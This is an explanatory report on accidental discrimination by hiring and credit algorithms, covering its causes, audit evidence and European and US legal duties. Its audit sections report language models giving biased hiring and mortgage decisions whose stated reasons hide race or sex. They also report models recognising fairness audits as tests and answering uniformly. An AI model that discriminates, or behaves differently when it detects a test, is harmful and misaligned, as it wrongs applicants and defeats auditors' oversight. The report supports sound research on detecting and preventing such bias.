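# Preventing algorithmic discrimination in hiring and credit: training, risk assessment, documentation and reporting

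## What is accidental discrimination by an algorithm, and which safeguards are recommended?

Employers use software to sort job applications, and lenders use it to decide who may borrow and at what interest rate. Anti-discrimination law forbids both from treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability. Software can still put a protected group at a disadvantage even if the organisation using it does not intend this, which is called accidental discrimination.

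Barocas and Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014; published in the California Law Review in 2016) that algorithmic discrimination is almost always unintentional. This is a judgement based on how the technology works, not on a count of cases. It is plausible because an employer who wants to discriminate has simpler means than building a statistical model, and victims already find discrimination by those means hard to prove.

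Software is not necessarily worse than the people it replaces, and many biased systems reproduce human bias. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a study for the Council of Europe (the human rights organisation of 46 European states), Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that the assessment depends largely on whether a system is compared with real human decisions or with those of an ideal world.

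### How a ranking or scoring system works

Suppose an employer wants software that ranks résumés. The developer, which is the organisation that builds the system, starts from past cases, for example the files of everyone the employer hired over the last ten years and how they turned out. It then picks a target, which is the outcome the software will predict. The target has to be something that can be counted, such as sales in the first year or staying longer than twelve months, so "a good employee" is too vague. Each past employee gets a label, "good" or "not good", according to that target. The developer also chooses the features, which are the facts about each person used in the calculation, such as degrees, years of experience and previous jobs.

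A learning program then searches the past cases for combinations of features that tend to go with the label "good". The result is a model, in effect a formula that turns a new applicant's features into a score. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people, sorts applicants by score, sets a cut-off and interviews those above it.

A credit-scoring model works the same way. The past cases are old loans, the target is usually default (failure to repay), and the features include income, existing debts and payment history. The score is the estimated chance of default. The lender approves applicants on one side of the cut-off and may charge different interest rates for different score bands.

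People make choices at every one of these steps. Barocas and Selbst (2015) emphasize the choice of target in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, a plain-language account for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A model estimates whatever somebody has decided to count as good. This is not an objective measure of who is good, because reasonable people could have decided otherwise.

In many organisations, a recruiter or loan officer looks at the score and takes the final decision. This protects applicants less than one might expect, because people tend to follow a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. The person may lack the time, context or skill to disagree. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that people may also follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. The study therefore treats the risks of fully and partly automated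 decisions as largely the same.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A lender that took points off every woman's credit score would be discriminating directly. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US law, means applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Under the European definition, an organisation can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

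Indirect discrimination does not depend on the organisation's intention, because courts look at the effects of the rule. Most accidental discrimination by software is therefore indirect. But a gap in outcomes between groups does not decide the case, because the rule may still be justified, and it can be hard to predict whether a court will find that it is.

A common measure of the gap is the adverse impact ratio:

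adverse impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most favoured group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the interview or the loan, and the most favoured group is the one with the highest rate. A ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same selection rate, and a lower ratio means a wider gap.

Applicants can rarely tell whether an algorithm has discriminated against them. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a customer whose bank automatically refuses a loan on its website. The customer sees only their own refusal, without a reason, and cannot tell whether the bank turns down a disproportionate share of women. The bank has the figures, or could collect them. This is a major reason to place safeguards inside the organisation instead of waiting for complaints.

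### Five routes to an unintended result

Barocas and Selbst traced unintentional discrimination to five points in building a model: the choice of target, the labels on past cases, the sample of cases, the features, and proxies.

The choice of target can do harm even when all the data are accurate. Suppose an employer defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people may live further from the city centre and depend on slow roads or unreliable trains, so they arrive late more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, this target puts them at a disadvantage, even if they do every other part of the job better than their colleagues.

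Labels pose a different problem because they often record what somebody thought of a person rather than how that person performed. If an employer rejected candidates with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges for years, its files will associate those degrees with rejection. Software trained on these files will reproduce the pattern because it cannot distinguish sound past judgements from prejudiced ones.

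The standard illustration comes from admissions at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which in the 1980s received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes how a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview and to remove inconsistencies between selectors. He studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

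The program was also marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, whatever their academic record. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or origin. The Commission for Racial Equality, then the British enforcement body for race relations law, found the school guilty of discrimination. The editorial, which the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems) reproduces in full, stressed that the program had copied the selectors' bias and added none of its own. Its close match with their gradings had looked like a sign of quality.

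Zuiderveen Borgesius presents St George's as a case of biased training data. That is essentially right, but Franglen fitted the program to the old decisions by hand, whereas a modern developer would use a learning algorithm. The score also used sex and presumed origin directly, so the case looks more like direct discrimination than a neutral rule that happened to have a discriminatory effect.

The sample of past cases can also mislead, even if every label in it is fair. Barocas and Selbst imagine an employer that has few older workers. The older people who excel in a job may have different credentials and backgrounds from the younger people who excel in it. Because the records include so few older workers, the software will mostly learn the traits of successful young employees and score older applicants by those traits. Lenders have a similar problem because they know how a loan turned out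 only for the people they lent to.

Features cause harm when they are too coarse. Many US employers give great weight to a degree from a famous university, although it may reveal little about the skills a job requires. Members of some racial groups graduate from such universities less often, so an employer who relies on the degree will overlook capable people in those groups more often than in others. More detailed information, such as a work sample, would show which applicants are capable, but it costs money, whereas the name of a university comes free with the résumé. Barocas and Selbst thought that new sources of data might help, and reported that some recruitment tools had already made employers' workforces more diverse by finding skilled people without the usual credentials.

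A proxy is a permitted input, such as postcode, that carries information about a protected characteristic. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loans, with no data on skin colour. The model links a certain postcode with default. If most residents of that postcode share a racial origin, the bank will refuse people of that origin at a high rate while using a criterion that looks neutral. Deleting the protected characteristic from the data does not prevent this, and deleting every input that correlates with it may make the predictions much less useful.

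Evolv, a US company that made software for predicting which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It knew that distance could stand in for race because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so it removed distance from the score. Other companies went on using distance. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious general way to settle such cases, because nobody has fixed how closely an input must track a protected characteristic before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be to justify using it anyway. If an employer dropped distance from its features but kept "rarely late" as its target, distance would still affect the score indirectly, because the model would rely on other signs of a long commute.

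The five routes do not all have the same remedy. When labels are prejudiced, samples are skewed or features are coarse, the model misjudges people, and better data should make it both more accurate and fairer. A proxy may cause harm because the model is accurate and the trait that the employer or lender wants is unevenly spread between groups, often as a result of earlier discrimination. Barocas and Selbst concluded in their 2016 article that the only sure way to protect the disadvantaged group in that case is to accept less accurate decisions overall. That seems too strong as a general rule, because it assumes that the model in use is already the most accurate one available. A developer who looks further may find a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model or rule that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap between groups.

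### What the 2018 study advises

Zuiderveen Borgesius first recommends that organisations teach managers, lawyers and computer scientists that a system can discriminate by accident. This could help because in many of the known examples, the organisation did not intend to discriminate and might have prevented the harm if it had known about the risk. Education might also reduce automation bias among employees who work with a system's recommendations.

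An organisation that starts a project should then assess and reduce the risks. People from several disciplines, such as computer science and law, define the risks together. The organisation keeps a written record of the assessment and its response, and monitors the system once it is in use. It often also reports to the public or to an oversight body.

The work needs people from several disciplines because the five routes involve choices that are not purely technical. For example, computer scientists working alone end up deciding whether "rarely late" is a fair description of a good employee, and they often find it hard to explain to senior managers what is at stake. They need support from management, including time and money set aside for this work. The risks also differ by sector, so the group should include someone with experience in hiring or lending. The study also suggests an ethics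 committee and recommends consulting academics, civil society groups and the people the system may affect.

To assess the risks, the study suggests an impact assessment, a structured, written examination of whom a system could harm and what the organisation will do about it. European data protection law already requires one for some risky uses of personal data, which could serve as a model, since no method designed specifically for AI existed at the time. Organisations have to keep monitoring a system after launch because the conditions it models change, and the risks change with them. They should consider publishing the impact assessment and a yearly report on the system's operation. The study also recommends leaving out certain inputs, as Evolv did with distance, and hiring a more diverse workforce. Public bodies, and companies too, could adopt a sunset clause, under which they evaluate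 a system after about three years and consider abolishing it if the results are disappointing.

The study is a review of existing literature, not an experiment, and its author described it as a "quick scan" because of limits on length. The author therefore writes cautiously that organisations "might" have prevented the harm and that education could "perhaps" help. The advice is based on reasoning, and it assumes that organisations discriminate by accident because they do not know the risk, and that they will act once they know it.

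The St George's case supports the first of these better than the second. Many staff did not know what the program contained, which education could have corrected. But Lowry and Macpherson also wrote that the staff who did know had failed to report the bias. The case came to light only because two senior lecturers, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, went to the Commission in December 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalled that most colleagues then shunned him, and that he heard he had brought the school into disrepute and lost any chance of becoming a professor. This is one man's account, given more than thirty years after the event, but it suggests that knowing about a risk is not enough, and that staff also need someone to report it to and some protection when they do.

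The Commission's recommendations, made thirty years before the 2018 list, cover much of the same ground. It recommended that everyone who takes part in selection be trained in the risk of discrimination and find out what any computer program in the process contains, and that no single person have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted the national application form to ask about racial origin, so that somebody could monitor acceptance rates. Without that question, the figures for St George's had been misleading. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, so St George's looked like one of the better schools. But no one knew how many minority applicants each school had received, so no one could calculate or compare their selection rates.

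### What the Council of Europe has issued since

The Council of Europe published a longer study of AI, equality and discrimination in 2023. In 2024 it adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law more broadly. That year it also convened a committee of experts to draft a recommendation on AI and equality by 2025. According to iHub's *Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius advises Council of Europe on AI and discrimination* (2024), Zuiderveen Borgesius, who wrote the 2018 study, joined the committee as an independent expert.

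*Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), another report for the Council of Europe, reviewed the problem while governments were considering the draft. It deals mainly with public administrations, but Xenidis counts inadequate testing and monitoring by developers and deployers among the reasons why discrimination goes unnoticed. She also cites concern that case workers in public employment agencies lack training and guidance for the tools they use. Xenidis is blunter about cost than the previous report was. Organisations buy these systems to save money, and she argues that trained staff, representative data and proper audits may be expensive enough to cancel out the savings.

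On 4 March 2026, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the drafting committee's text as the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* (2026). The recommendation is not binding, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* notes. It is addressed to governments, whereas the 2018 advice was addressed directly to organisations. It lists employment and banking among the fields that need particular attention, and it expressly recognises discrimination by proxy.

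Most of the 2018 safeguards reappear in the recommendation, but some are recommended more strongly than others. States should introduce or maintain impact assessments, which developers and deployers carry out before a system goes into use and repeat throughout its life. They should "strongly encourage" continuous testing and bias audits (measurements of a system's results by group, often by an outside party). They should consider giving equality bodies (the public agencies that promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination) a right to test systems themselves. The Committee of Ministers asks states only to encourage training, which came first in 2018. A separate recommendation of September 2026 covers general education about AI. Cuomo (2026), in *Council of Europe places education at the heart of response*, lists workers among the people that recommendation is meant to help.

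States should require developers and deployers to document their work on a system, including any steps they took to prevent or reduce bias, so that affected people, equality bodies and authorities can obtain this information, especially in legal proceedings. Governments should also apply existing rules of evidence or consider new ones, including rules that shift the burden of proof when a claimant alleges that an organisation took no preventive measures. The organisation would then have to show that it had not discriminated, and could begin with a record of its precautions.

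## How much do hiring and credit systems discriminate?

How much these precautions can achieve depends on how much hiring and credit systems discriminate. In 2019, Rovatsos, Mittelstadt and Koene found "frustratingly little empirical evidence" behind the concerns about biased algorithms in *Landscape Summary*, a review for the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Researchers have since run many experiments on language models, and a few have obtained records from real employers and lenders.

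If a researcher runs an experiment by submitting identical applications under different names, any gap in the responses is direct discrimination, because only the name differs. A gap in real applicants' selection rates can also reflect indirect discrimination and real differences in qualifications or credit risk between the groups.

### The human baseline

Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. They randomly assigned the applicants' characteristics, including distinctively Black or white names. Employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with white names. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, put the response rates in this experiment at 23–25%, so the adverse impact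 ratio was a little over 0.9.

The racial gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies with the widest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 individual companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. On average, contact rates for men and women did not differ significantly, although some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Being over forty lowered an applicant's contact rate by 0.6 percentage points, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL.

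Other experiments have found much wider gaps. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) draws its human benchmark from past studies of this kind. Employers in that benchmark respond positively to Black candidates 32% less often than to equally qualified white candidates, to disabled candidates 41% less often than to others, and to women 4% more often than to men. The racial gap in the experiment by Kline and colleagues was only about 8%, so whether software discriminates less than people depends heavily on which people it is compared with.

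The main difficulty in measuring discrimination in lending is separating it from differences in default risk. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) addressed this by studying mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that take on the default risk and charge lenders a set price for it. Default risk therefore gives a lender no reason to charge one borrower more than another in the same price band.

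Lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers higher interest rates, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. In a 2019 working paper, Bartlett and colleagues put the difference at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for house purchases and 3.6 for refinancing, or about $237 and $108 a year on a $300,000 loan. The published article estimates the total cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year, down from $765 million in the working paper.

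The study also compared traditional lenders with fintech lenders, which take applications online without a face-to-face meeting. The gaps were similar on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller at fintech lenders for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a US government agency.

Discrimination seems to play a smaller part in mortgage refusals than the raw figures suggest. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential data on real applications, including recommendations from automated underwriting systems, government-run software that assesses mortgage risk without using race. Minority applicants had lower credit scores and more debt relative to what they owned, and the software approved them less often. Risk factors in the data explained most of the gap in lenders' refusals. A gap of 1–2 percentage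 points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of it.

### Name-swap audits of language models

Employers can use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to assess job applications. In a name-swap audit, a researcher gives a model the same résumé several times, changing only the name, and compares the results. Each test costs little, so one audit can cover hundreds of thousands of applications.

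*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that three embedding models strongly favored white and male names. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan added names to more than 500 résumés, compared them with job descriptions in nine occupations and selected the 10% that matched each description best. Résumés with white names were selected significantly more often in 85.1% of tests, and those with Black names in 8.6%. Résumés with male names were selected significantly more often in 51.9% of tests, and those with female names in 11.1%. In every test comparing Black men with white men, résumés with white men's names were selected more often.

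These percentages are shares of tests, so they do not measure how wide the gaps were. They also depend on which names were used. Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that appear more often in written English than the Black names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from how common the names were.

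Most audits of newer chat models find the opposite. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) closely followed the design of Kline and colleagues. It created pairs of candidates, identical except for their names, for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, almost exactly the gap found among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap.

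The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models in this part of the audit favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes two other audits that found a preference for women. In one, Rozado tested 22 models across 70 professions, and nearly all the models favoured women. In the other, JobFair, seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues report that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men when assessing about 361,000 fictitious résumés.

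Wang and colleagues gave 29 models candidate profiles that explicitly stated sex, race and disability. The 20 models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones, compared with 41% less often in the human benchmark.

The most recent of these audits found almost no difference between racial groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking in hiring, lending and medical triage. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points,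 at an overall rate of 56%. Black names received ratings about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

### Why the audits disagree

Part of the explanation is how developers train the models. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably, a stage called post-training or alignment. Wang and colleagues compared ten models with and without this stage and found that it increased the advantage of women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates.

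To find out why models treated groups differently, researchers examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. In the safety data, texts advocating equal standing for disabled people were 34% less common than such texts for gender and 40% less common than such texts for race. This fits the gaps they found between groups, but it does not prove that the data caused them. Skipping post-training would not solve the problem, because although models without it had small gaps between groups, qualifications had almost no effect on their decisions.

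Wilson and Caliskan audited models trained mainly to match documents, which may be one reason their results look more like those of GPT-3.5-turbo than those of later chat models.

How much a model discriminates also depends on the prompt, the text that tells it what to do. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first ran simple tests in which they told models not to discriminate, and the gaps between groups were close to zero. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, even though the prompt still warned against bias. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. They persisted even when the researchers deleted every phrase about diversity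 from one company's description.

The usual checks would have missed this bias. Karvonen and Marks examined the models' explanations for their decisions and found none that mentioned race or sex. Removing names would not have been enough, because the models also favoured candidates who listed a historically Black college.

Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without such details. Their finding of near-parity is therefore consistent with the results of Karvonen and Marks's simple tests, and does not rule out larger gaps under realistic conditions. Vohra and Ravikiran also tested newer models, so some of the difference between the two studies may be real progress.

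The form of the question may also affect the results. In a study of charitable aid, Lukk found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal and did not find it. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's in hiring, but their measurements for lending and triage were too imprecise to do so. They found that the first candidate on a list gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, which is comparable to or larger than any effect of race they measured.

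An audit can also go wrong because the models recognise it as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted one application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. The models also identified such requests as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time when asked an open question about their purpose. An auditor learns little from these ties, so the researchers based their ranking results on candidates whose qualifications also varied.

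The researchers also nearly reported a false result. In one part of the audit, a change of wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 points, but the Black and white names were attached to different applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

Most of these audits measure average gaps in decisions, so they can miss other effects. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The candidate's name hardly changed the facts in the summaries, but it did change the evaluative language, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, these changes made outcomes less stable without consistently harming one group, so a conventional audit might not detect them.

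An employer therefore cannot rely on a published audit of the model it uses, and has to test the model with its own prompts, job postings and question format.

### Hiring software in use

Evidence from real hiring is much scarcer because employers and their suppliers hold the data. Lawsuits may reveal more. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action discrimination claims.

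The largest field study is by Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants through online games. A model compared each applicant's gameplay with that of at least 50 current employees in the same role, then recommended the applicant or not. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

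Pooling applications across jobs can hide disparities within individual jobs. If a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, for example, the totals for men and women could still be equal. When the researchers pooled all the applications, they found that the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.90. US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination if the gap is also statistically significant, but it applies this test to each job separately.

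Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio for each position. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed the screening.

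pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model it built, so these gaps arose despite a safeguard. The true number of affected positions may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the study left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. On the other hand, the gaps might be justified if the games predicted performance at work, which the researchers did not test.

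It is also unclear whether human recruiters would have done better. Bommasani and colleagues note that in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, employers discriminated against Black names for 7% of positions. That experiment measured how employers treated equally qualified applicants, whereas real applicants may differ in many ways, so comparing the two percentages cannot establish that the software was worse.

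When many companies use the same supplier's software, a flaw in it can also disadvantage the same person at several employers, while a biased recruiter affects applicants to only one. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the data from Kline and colleagues.

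In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) directly compared software with recruiters, using 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. A program suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could look at this list before searching the database, or ignore it. Their search results did not show candidates' names, photographs or sex.

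When Jobindex recruiters ignored the software's suggested candidates, they contacted women at 0.81 times the rate of men. The ratio would have been 0.70 if they had contacted only the software's top suggestions, and it was 0.85 when they looked at the suggestions and then did their own search. This suggests that people corrected some of the software's imbalance. The result is more hopeful than that of a University of Washington experiment, in which 528 participants mirrored the biases of a simulated AI.

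Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy seemed, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the kind of job. The comparison with the software is firmer because both ratios cover the same vacancies. Where recruiters looked at the list, the program's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71, against 0.85 for the people recruiters contacted. But the ratios compare women and men in the whole database, not just those qualified for each job, so a ratio below 1 is not in itself evidence of discrimination. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

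### Credit models and mortgage lending

Lenders have long used statistical models, so the question for them is often whether a more sophisticated model will widen gaps between groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning by receiving a lower risk estimate.

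This can happen if a more flexible model combines permitted inputs into a proxy for race. It can also happen if the model finds real patterns in risk that a simpler formula misses, and those patterns mostly favour groups that are already better off.

Fuster and colleagues also used a model of the mortgage market to simulate what lenders would do with the new estimates. In a column for VoxEU, they explain that machine learning would help disadvantaged groups get mortgages but would have unequal effects on interest rates. A lender that monitored only its approval rates would therefore see an improvement and could miss a growing gap in interest rates. The researchers did not observe lenders actually switching to machine learning.

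Evidence from actual lending is broadly consistent with this. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white borrowers, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gap in access was smaller and the gap in cost was slightly larger. This association does not prove that the software caused either difference. The study also found cost gaps close to zero overall, which is hard to reconcile with the higher interest rates Bartlett and colleagues reported.

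Racial disparities in mortgage terms seem to persist across types of lender. *Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending* compared large and small banks, credit unions, fintech firms and other non-bank lenders, using US mortgage records from 2018 to 2023. Black and Hispanic borrowers consistently received less favourable terms than white borrowers, after adjustment for characteristics of the loan, the borrower and the region. The analysis cannot rule out differences in risk that the records do not capture, which Bhutta and colleagues found to matter.

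The evidence on language models in credit comes from experiments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues varied the applicant's race and credit score in real loan applications, then asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gap appeared at all credit score levels and was widest at the lower end. A later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), found the same pattern in several generations of models, including when names and locations were the only signs of race.

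In their 2026 audit, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in loan approvals. They used newer models, but they had only 12 synthetic credit files, whereas Bowen and colleagues used real applications. Neither experiment shows what happens when a bank uses a language model with its own data and prompts.

In the 2024 version, Bowen and colleagues eliminated the gap by telling the model to make unbiased decisions. In the 2025 version, they also found that simple changes to the prompt could reduce the disparities at low cost. Lenders should be cautious about relying on this, because the same kind of instruction failed in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests when the prompt included realistic details about the company.

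## What does the law require organisations to do?

Telling a model to be unbiased is voluntary, and in many places so are stronger safeguards. Anti-discrimination law holds employers and lenders responsible for the results of their decisions, whatever precautions they took. Newer laws require specific precautions, such as a written assessment or human review.

Both kinds of law became weaker in 2026. The European Union postponed its main duties for hiring and credit systems by sixteen months, and Colorado repealed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. The US federal government removed indirect discrimination from its main regulation on fair lending. As of December 2026, the principal duties are these:

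| Law | Main duties for employers or lenders | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for refusing credit | The 1970s |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Data protection impact assessment; limits on fully automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, all systems | Measures to support employees' understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
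| California employment regulations | Four years of records | 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois House Bill 3773 | Notice that the employer uses AI | 1 January 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Notice, and an opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Notices, three years of records, correction of data, human review | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management by developers and human oversight by deployers; for lenders, also a fundamental rights impact assessment | 2 December 2027 |

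### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, so it covers almost any system that ranks applicants or scores borrowers. Article 35 requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. The listed cases include systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, if decisions with legal or similarly serious effects are based on it. Software that screens every job applicant or estimates every borrower's chance of default will usually fit that description, even if an employee makes the final decision.

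The organisation must describe what it will do with the data and why, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and set out how it will address those risks. Where appropriate, it must also ask the affected people or their representatives for their views. If a high risk still remains, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. Discrimination is one of the risks to consider, but Article 35 does not require the organisation to calculate selection rates by group or to publish the assessment.

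Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Examples in the GDPR's preamble include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and demand that a human intervene.

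An organisation could try to avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee approve every score. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. An employer whose recruiters almost always follow a ranking might be in a similar position, but the case was not about hiring.

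The GDPR may change. A separate EU proposal to amend it was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The original proposal would have weakened Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped that change.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties for developers (which it calls providers) and deployers. These duties are heaviest for uses the act classifies as high-risk, which include recruiting and selecting employees and assessing individuals' creditworthiness.

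The duty to train staff covers all AI systems, whatever their level of risk. From February 2025, developers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their employees knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development of AI literacy". Organisations must consider what their employees already know and which groups of people the system will be used on, but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

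The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones. An employer that offers its recruiters a short general course on AI would probably comply with the new version, even if the course hardly covered discrimination.

The duties for high-risk systems go much further. A developer must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. This means identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluating them, taking measures against them, and repeating these steps as information comes in from use. It must also examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. The amended act allows it to use sensitive data for this under strict conditions. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes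 helping them stay aware of automation bias and letting them disregard or override its output.

Article 26 sets out the main duties of deployers. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also inform the people they make AI-assisted decisions about.

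Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The text in the European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment has to contain:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
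- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for complaints.

The deployer then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the act. The deployer can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the developer, but must update the information when circumstances change. If its data protection impact assessment already covers some of the required points, the new assessment only has to complement it.

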